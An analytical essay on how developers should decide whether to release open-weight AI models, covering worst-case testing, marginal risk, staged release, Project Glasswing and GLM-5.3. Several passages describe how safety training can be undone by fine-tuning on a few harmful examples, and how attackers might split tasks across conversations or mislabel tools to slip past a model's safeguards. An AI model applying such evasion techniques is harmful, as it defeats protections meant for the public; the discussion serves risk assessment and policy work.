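When OpenAI published the gpt-oss study, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as High capability in biology. There is a reasonable case for accepting more capability in a hosted model, because its developer can watch for misuse and close accounts.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this difference a general principle in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their employers, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight model developer Z.AI, issued the framework together. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They also want developers to measure the most that a well-resourced user could get out of the weights, which may be far more than the model does as released.

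People who argue for assuming the worst plausible use consider the model's abilities, the settings in which people will run it, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publishing the weights creates more possible settings and attackers, even if the model's abilities stay the same. It can also strengthen society's defences, because defenders can run and adapt the model themselves, but that helps only if they adapt faster than attackers do.

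Much of the case for a lower threshold rests on how easily people can retrain open models. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Attackers may not need to collect the examples, since the model can write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for customer service might remove some of that protection by accident. One skilled team can publish a modified copy for everyone, including people who could not have made it themselves.

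Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to protect a model for longer than adding safeguards afterwards. In studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training much better. OpenAI tried a milder form of filtering with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of some biology data, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Even thorough filtering is less reliable for models that use tools, because a search tool can put the missing information into the context, where the model may be able to use it.

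The framework sorts models into three zones for release decisions. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, but should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI took a cautious route with its own GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company widened hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

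Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold for open models should be. They leave this to an overall judgment and accept that developers with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. Their principle seems right, but a developer can't determine from it whether a score of 60 is low enough.

### Where the worst case stops

Critics can object that a worst case has no natural limit. With enough money, time and expertise, an attacker could probably use almost any capable model to cause serious harm. If developers had to rule that out before release, they could release almost no capable models.

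The attacker imagined in the gpt-oss study could not build a comparable model from scratch. This suggests that a developer can reasonably leave out attackers who could, because they would gain much less from the release. That still leaves a wide range of attackers, from a teenager with a laptop to a well-funded criminal group.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes a way to describe attackers. Before testing, the developer would state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time, each on a scale of four or five levels. The levels for money range from under $1,000 to $10 million or more, and those for time from less than a day to more than six months. The attacker in the gpt-oss study would be at the second-highest level for money, $1 million to $10 million. They would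 be at least at the second-highest level for technical skill, because they can change a model's weights.

These descriptions should affect how developers test. An attacker with one day and $500 might get a few attempts at a task, while a patient, well-funded one might get hundreds. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought this many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

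Zhang's scheme leaves the developer to choose the worst case. It allows 12,500 possible profiles (five attributes with five levels each and one with four), and the top levels for money and time have no upper limit. Attackers can also help one another. METR mentions a case outside OpenAI's assumptions in which a biology start-up does major retraining and then publishes the improved weights. Someone with little money could download them, so a limit on each attacker's budget doesn't necessarily limit what that attacker can use.

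Still, stating a limit is much better than leaving it vague, because people can debate whether $1 million is the right budget but can't easily debate what counts as "well-resourced". Zhang found many such phrases in the safety frameworks of twelve developers as of April 2026. The most specific framework, from the start-up Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Others, including those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, describe no particular attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, have published little on the subject, although they can do the least about misuse after release.

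### What developers promise and what rules require

In an earlier review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. One criterion was whether a company explains how post-training enhancements affect its assessment of a model. On that criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 50% each, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Microsoft had promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

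The scores are for written commitments, so a company's actual testing may be better or worse. Some of the documents have changed since the review. Zhang lists new versions from Anthropic and Meta, both dated April 2026. In its new version, Meta aims to model competent and motivated attackers, including their money and their access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories. This is closer to the worst-case approach, though a company can state such an aim without testing every new tool.

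The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal matter. Developers of general models that pose "systemic" risks can show that they comply with the Act by signing a Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Tse and colleagues explain that the Code also applies to open models with systemic risk, whose developers must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible as its provider once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. That could cover heavy retraining, but it is less clear whether it would cover a company that only attaches new tools without changing the weights.

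In the United States, the argument became heated in July 2026, after reports that officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on 27 July, denying that the company had ever advocated a ban. He called instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber and biological risks and for alignment risks, meaning that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic (2026) had made a broader proposal in its June policy framework, asking governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results.

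Amodei thinks open models may well be riskier, because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them, but he wants tests to settle the question. He is particularly worried about biology, where he fears an attacker could act quickly while a defence such as a vaccine would take years. Tests can measure only what a model can do, so somebody still has to decide how much ability is acceptable. By Tse and colleagues' reasoning, that limit should be stricter for open models, even if all models take the same test.

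### Can testers stand in for the world's users?

A small group of testers will miss things that millions of users find. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. Outside reviews can also face tight time limits, while users of published weights have no deadline. For the review of gpt-oss, OpenAI told METR to recommend only changes that it could carry out within 14 business days.

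Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that finding out whether a few dangerous abilities are within reach is easier than predicting every use, and that testers can use better training methods and more computing power than most attackers have. Outside reviewers can also improve the tests. After METR asked for further checks on one biology test, OpenAI fixed a version that had overstated the models' performance and retested all the models. The buffer is meant to cover what testers still miss.

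This reply works fairly well while models are far below the danger level, but less well as they approach it. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A model isn't shown to be safe just because tests find no danger. If a developer can't rule out danger in a model it hosts, it can fall back on other safeguards, but for an open-weight model, a strict version of the worst-case view would mean not publishing the weights.

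Other people also publish modified versions of a released model, and these need testing too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the difficulty of evaluating thousands of them, particularly given the computing needed to simulate attacks that retrain each one. A developer could test its own release very thoroughly and still know little about the version that most people eventually run.

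### The cost of caution

Withholding weights can harm research and competition. Tse and colleagues note that some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights. Open models also let hospitals and others keep sensitive data on their own computers, and let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. They help cybersecurity defenders too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in after safeguards on hosted models had hindered its work.

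Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that developers of closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. That is a good reason to have people outside those companies set the thresholds and check the tests, but it doesn't show that the risks are small.

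Supporters of caution mostly reply that developers have choices between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, which would let developers share even quite capable models under suitable conditions. Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The burden of testing could also fall. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls for research into which evaluations are equally effective, so that regulators can choose the less burdensome ones.

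The strongest reason for caution is that a developer that holds a model back now can still publish it next year, but can't recall it once it is published. Waiting also causes permanent losses, such as a year of research, but for most models these are probably much smaller than the harm in the worst case. If a model is far below the danger level, there is little reason to wait, even with a generous safety margin.

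Caution achieves much less when people can already download a similar model elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues took this into account by comparing gpt-oss with existing open models. But they also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level of capability.

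## The case for judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI was estimating marginal risk when it compared the retrained gpt-oss with models that people could already download. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. Some researchers think developers should judge most releases this way, because a developer can't list all of a model's later uses. They would weigh the added risk against the added benefit and put the main defences where harm would occur. A bank's fraud checks, for instance, can work without the bank knowing which model a fraudster used.

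The benefit of a release also has to be judged by what it adds. If people can already download a nearly identical model, a new release adds little risk, but probably little benefit as well.

### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security into six steps for assessing how people might misuse open-weight models. Applied to phishing, in which an email tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file, the steps look roughly like this:

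1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Suppose a small criminal group wants an open model to write emails tailored to each recipient.
2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models existed, and a person can write a convincing one in a few minutes.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email providers filter messages, and browsers block known malicious sites.
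4. Look for evidence of added risk. The group may find more victims with the open model than with a hosted model, or than with no model at all.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Email providers could improve their filters, perhaps with the help of the same model.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The analysis might assume, for example, that filters catch AI-written emails about as often as human-written ones.

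Some invented numbers show how the steps fit together. Suppose the group sends a million emails a month, filters stop 99% of them, and 1% of recipients fall for the scam. That makes 100 victims a month. If an open model makes the emails more convincing, so that 1.5% of recipients fall for them, there are 150. But a hosted model might have brought the number to 140 before its provider closed the group's account. The open release then adds 50 victims compared with no model, but only 10 compared with the hosted one. If email providers respond by stopping 99.4% of the emails, the number of victims with the open model falls to 90, which is fewer than before the group had any model.

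Real numbers are much harder to find. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of targeted phishing, for example, did not cover existing defences, evidence of added risk, or its own assumptions. A developer therefore can't learn from it how much risk a release would add, though this doesn't mean that the study was wrong or that the risk is small.

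The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases. They judged the added risk of open models for automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers and defenders both already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. But they judged the added risk to be considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then run the result on a laptop without any expertise. Better safeguards on future models would not affect the copies people already have.

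Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete method for deciding on releases, since it has no way to weigh risks against benefits. An analyst also has to name a threat before assessing it, so the framework misses any use that nobody has thought of. That is a serious gap for models that can learn new tools, and it is one reason why people who judge a release by what it adds rely so much on defences outside the model.

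### Why a model can't recognise a phishing email

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave another reason in their March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is a regular email. It might contain an urgent deadline and a request to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails in order to reliably refuse to write phishing emails.

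They make the same argument about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. It applies to disinformation too, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

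The exceptions are outputs that are harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included intimate images made without consent, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still consider it worthwhile for a developer to make its model refuse all requests for intimate images, but refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify. So a safeguard inside the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, if it doesn't block too much harmless use. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless.

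Tools mostly strengthen their argument. A model with tools can look up where someone works, then write and send them a message, but an honest salesperson's agent would make the same tool calls. The model also receives only a description of each tool, so someone could name a tool `send_newsletter` and have it do something different with the text. A criminal can also split a job across several conversations so that the whole plan never appears in the model's context.

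On the other hand, an agent that carries out an entire attack, from researching the victim to using the stolen password, would have plenty of evidence of what was happening. Developers could go further and give models access to more information, such as a user's search history, to help them infer the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) because it would give AI systems more access and more power over decisions.

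They accept that hosted models may have a safety advantage. A provider can review hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. But in 2024 they found little public evidence of how well this monitoring worked.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

*AI as Normal Technology* extends the argument from single releases to government policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to deal with harm from any source. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights.

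Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, a scarce material that inspectors can control. The main techniques for building AI models are widely known, and training gets cheaper over time, so a government that wanted to keep an ability scarce would have to restrict more and more people. If the policy failed, perhaps because someone leaked a model's weights, a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can give society only a little time to prepare.

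Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. Fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs, are free to download and have long been able to find flaws on a scale people can't match. Software makers could run them on their own code, with better access to it than an attacker would have, and fix the flaws they found. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the change was not painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

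Resilience requires work from many more people than a ban does. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies all need better security, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little to help them. This is a weakness in the argument, because a developer releasing a model has to consider hospitals' current defences, which may be much worse than they would have been with better policy.

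Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that encouraging open models could make it harder to control a superintelligent AI, if anyone builds one. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changed course could restrict only models not yet released.

### What governments and companies have concluded

The US government adopted marginal risk as its standard in a July 2024 report by the NTIA (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which is part of the Commerce Department. In NTIA's *Background* chapter, the agency counts a risk of open weights as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

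- The risk is greater than it would be if the developer kept the weights closed.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
- It goes beyond the risk from open models that are already available.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights "at this time". It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later.

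Two years later, the government restricted closed models first. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in early June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most powerful models. Screening users was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Some customers became more interested in open models, which no company or government could withdraw. Interest had already been growing because of cost. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that fall probably came before the restrictions.

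The administration also set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told American companies on 4 August that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. This is odd from a marginal-risk point of view, because the programme covers models that their developers can still monitor and withdraw but leaves out models that nobody can. The choice may be practical, though, since a government can't easily get a foreign company to volunteer.

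In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. That is a problem for the NTIA's approach, which depends on collecting evidence about how people use open models.

Much of the technology industry takes a more favourable view of open weights. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, had two dozen signatories on its first day (AI News, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and the list later grew to about 270, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive responded with his call for mandatory testing.

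The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would require less than Kapoor and colleagues' six steps, which have an analyst look for threats before anyone has suffered from them. The signatories also don't estimate how much risk any particular model adds.

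Most of the big technology companies that signed the letter have a business interest in open models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the letter's argument, though the companies' interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Rules for people who modify models

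If many dangers arise after release, governments could regulate the people who create those dangers. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider regulating downstream developers, meaning anyone who modifies another developer's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building a scaffold around it. Anderljung had also led the 2023 paper that argued for caution before release. Steinberger would count as a downstream developer, but a company that used an unmodified model would not.

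Regulating everyone who modifies a model would be impractical. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and small firms might give up if they faced heavy paperwork. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance. Where governments regulate the original developers, Williams and colleagues would also require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if modified models still caused enough harm.

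In their sketch of such a rule, a downstream developer has duties only if the original model is already regulated and the developer knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or has some other reason to think their changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement at high-risk tasks, and heavy use of computing power. Anyone covered would have to register and then show either that their changes had not raised the risk too far or that they had dealt with the risk.

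Steinberger's WhatsApp connection would probably fall outside the rule, which seems reasonable, but a dangerous scaffold could too. Building one may take almost no computing power and leave the safeguards unchanged, so regulators would have to rely on someone noticing that the model had become much better at a high-risk task. Criminals would not register, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties they suggest for original developers, such as watching for risky modifications, would be impractical for open models.

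Companies that run models for other people may be easier to regulate. In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor for misuse and report it. Many users of the largest open models depend on a host because those models need expensive hardware. The rule would not cover people who run smaller models at home.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a particular modification was responsible.

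### Small steps that add up

The obvious flaw in judging each release against existing models is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose again that a model is dangerous once it scores 80 on some test. The best open model scores 60, and developers agree to publish a new one only if it scores at most 5 points higher.

| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added in total |
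|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 68 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 72 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 76 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 80 | 4 | 20 |

Every release passes, even though the fifth is dangerous, and no one has decided whether a rise of 20 points is acceptable. The NTIA's conditions allow this because they compare future models with those already released. The agency warns that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one, but it sets no limit on the total rise.

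Developers could instead keep the baseline fixed at the original 60. If they allowed a total rise of 10 points, they would have to hold back the third model. This works only if they all agree, because once a rival has published a model that scores 71, holding back one that scores 72 prevents very little. Marginal risk is therefore a fairly good measure of what one developer can achieve alone, but a poor rule for an entire industry. A limit on the total would probably have to come from a government or an agreement between developers.

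Supporters of resilience can reply that the danger level isn't fixed either. If better defences raised it by 3 points with every release, the gap of 20 would shrink by only one point each time and take 20 releases to close instead of five. If they raised it by 4 points each time, the gap would never close. This is a good reply as long as somebody checks that defences are improving that fast, which can't be done just by comparing each new model with the last one.

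The baseline can also fall. A developer could have published an open model shortly before June 2026 on the grounds that Fable 5 already offered everyone the same abilities. Within weeks Fable 5 was offline, and only the open model would still have been available. An open model that people have already downloaded is a much more reliable baseline than a hosted one, which can be taken offline.

### Evidence that comes after release

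Marginal risk is also hard to measure early enough to guide a release decision. The NTIA acknowledged that most research covers models that are already public, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after release. For open weights, that evidence mainly helps developers decide about the next model.

Closed models can give early warning. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* treats their abilities as a sign of what open models will be able to do months or years later. Narayanan and Kapoor would change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They think it is pointless to ask whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want testers to build the most effective attacks they can, so that defenders learn which attacks to expect.

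Supporters of this approach would have outsiders run these tests, because a developer may prefer not to look for dangerous uses it can't prevent. If it found one, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. OpenAI's attempt to misuse gpt-oss is a partial counterexample. The company did look, but it could have chosen not to publish its findings.

Supporters of worst-case planning want tests much like these, but they would respond to an alarming result by withholding the weights, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would mainly use it to prepare defences.

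### When attackers gain more than defenders

Resilience works best when a new ability helps defenders at least as much as attackers. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that this would remain roughly true of the ability to find software flaws. That is less certain now. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding such flaws and strictly limited access to it. Attackers can also adopt a new model faster because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in a May 2026 essay, they don't have to go through organisations' slow process for adopting new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to upset the balance for a while, as the early internet did. The Decoder reported in July that even recent open models such as Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests, which gave defenders some time.

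Biology is a harder case for this view, because defences such as vaccines take much longer than software fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information was never the main obstacle for a would-be attacker, who must also obtain materials, work safely with living organisms and spread the result. Governments can intervene at those points by screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. In support, Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information.

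Those studies tested much weaker models, and they tested access to information instead of practical help. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly criticized one of them, by OpenAI, for not examining whether AI could help someone obtain a laboratory, materials and equipment. This gap matters more when models can use tools, because an agent more capable than Coscientist might supply some of the practical knowledge that an inexperienced attacker lacks. Screening also protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it.

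The marginal-risk framework can account for all this. If testers find that a model adds risk in biology and that defenders have no quick response, both findings count against release, as similar findings did for intimate images. But Kapoor and colleagues don't say what a developer should do when weak evidence leaves the added risk unclear. For a mild harm such as slightly better spam, it seems reasonable to publish and see what happens. For a possible pandemic, the developer should probably wait, even if the evidence is equally weak.

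## The case for releasing in stages and watching how the model is used

Delaying a release helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime or somebody uses the time to prepare. Supporters of staged release would therefore let a few people use the model first, watch what they do with it, and widen access in steps that the developer can reverse. They accept that nobody can list a model's uses in advance, and expect to discover many of them by watching people use the model.

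Developers release models in stages to learn how people use and misuse them, and to give defenders, such as companies that maintain widely used software, time to prepare before attackers have the same abilities. Giving defenders a head start works best if the first users are few and carefully chosen, but a developer learns most about misuse from a large and varied group that includes people it would not have chosen.

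Suppose one user in 10,000 would put the model to some dangerous use. If the developer picked users at random, a first stage with 200 users would have a 2% chance of including such a person, while a stage with 30,000 would have a 95% chance. Vetting, which is meant to keep such people out, lowers the chance further. A first stage without dangerous use is therefore weak evidence about how the public will use the model.

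### From GPT-2 to deployment corrections

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use the model to write deceptive text on a large scale. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version's weights. At each step, OpenAI could look for misuse of the versions already published and decide whether to continue, but it could not take those versions back.

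OpenAI chose hosted access for GPT-3 in 2020, which let the company undo any step of the release if something went wrong.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, turned this into a plan for emergencies. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they expected that some dangers might appear only after release, for instance when people gave a model new tools. They described five kinds of correction:

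1. Block particular users or groups of users.
2. Limit how often people can use the model.
3. Restrict its abilities or features, for instance by filtering its answers or shortening its context.
4. Prohibit certain uses, such as high-stakes ones.
5. Shut the model down.

In one of their scenarios, Company A raises the hourly limit on customers' prompts after a long period of safe use. Some customers had been building agents on its model, but the old limit stopped the agents a few minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes the agents usable, and start-ups sell them to the general public.

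Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. A worldwide network of agents also turns out to be hunting for trade secrets about computer chips. Company A restores the old limit, except for approved customers such as emergency services, and informs its other customers and the relevant government agencies. It lifts the limit again several months later, after the attackers are identified and it has added more tracking and restrictions.

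This invented scenario shows how an ordinary business decision can change what people do with a model. The change came from Company A raising a quota, not from retraining or a remarkable new tool, so the company had an obvious step to reverse. Its monitoring worked less well, since journalists found the campaign first. Late detection matters because withdrawing access, even if it takes only minutes, doesn't undo harm that has already happened.

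Withdrawing access also hurts customers who depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to cover possible restrictions in their contracts and to plan fallback systems. They exclude open-weight models from their proposal because a developer can't enforce most of these corrections on copies that other people hold.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic thought the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

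Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

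Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results on 22 May. About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of that severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

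Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The number of serious flaws fell steeply between discovery and repair:

| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
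| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic passed on without a human check, because maintainers had asked for them directly. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the reported flaws. Anthropic says that many reports were recent and that it may have missed some patches, but also that open-source maintainers were already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

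Companies can move faster when they fix their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, customers used that model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that, at least for open-source software, a shortage of people to make repairs limited the benefit of the head start much more than the model's ability did.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

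The complaint about patches seems fair, since finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed. Some of the secrecy is justified, though, because security researchers normally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. Six outside security firms also did most of the checking. Schneier was probably wrong about Mythos's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

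*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such abilities to defend themselves. Two hundred partners are at most about one in a thousand of those who would need them, although fixing widely used software also protects many organisations that never use the model.

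In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of the same underlying model, one of which, Fable 5, was released to the public. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics, including some in cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions, sometimes for harmless requests. It provided Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners.

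This was a sensible way to widen access, because the public got most of the model's abilities while only a small group kept access to the most dangerous ones. But the general release came only 63 days after the first announcement, and outsiders can't easily tell what had changed in the final week. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote that it didn't have them. Outsiders could have judged this more easily if Anthropic had based the release on published test results.

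### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai faced a similar decision on 14 August, but with a model whose weights it intended to publish. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but it acknowledges in the model's official description, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". It was most surprised by the gain in exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, which tests this skill, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, so the whole gain came from later training. Mythos 5 scored 78.0, but GLM-5.3 slightly beat it at finding flaws.

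eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that during the delay, only vetted security partners could use the sensitive exploitation features. Other customers could use a hosted version, and Z.ai added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while supporting defensive work. The company also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan maintainers' code. It published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the main one, somewhat as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

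eWeek quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI had issued a risk framework jointly with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a completely independent observer, but his point about precedent doesn't depend on whether the delay was long enough.

The news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity. Z.ai's restrictions became largely ineffective when it published the weights, which people have since downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

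If a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, a two-week delay leaves no time to find the flaw, check it or get users to install the patch. The delay therefore gave defenders a very short head start. It makes more sense as time for testing, which is how Z.ai described it.

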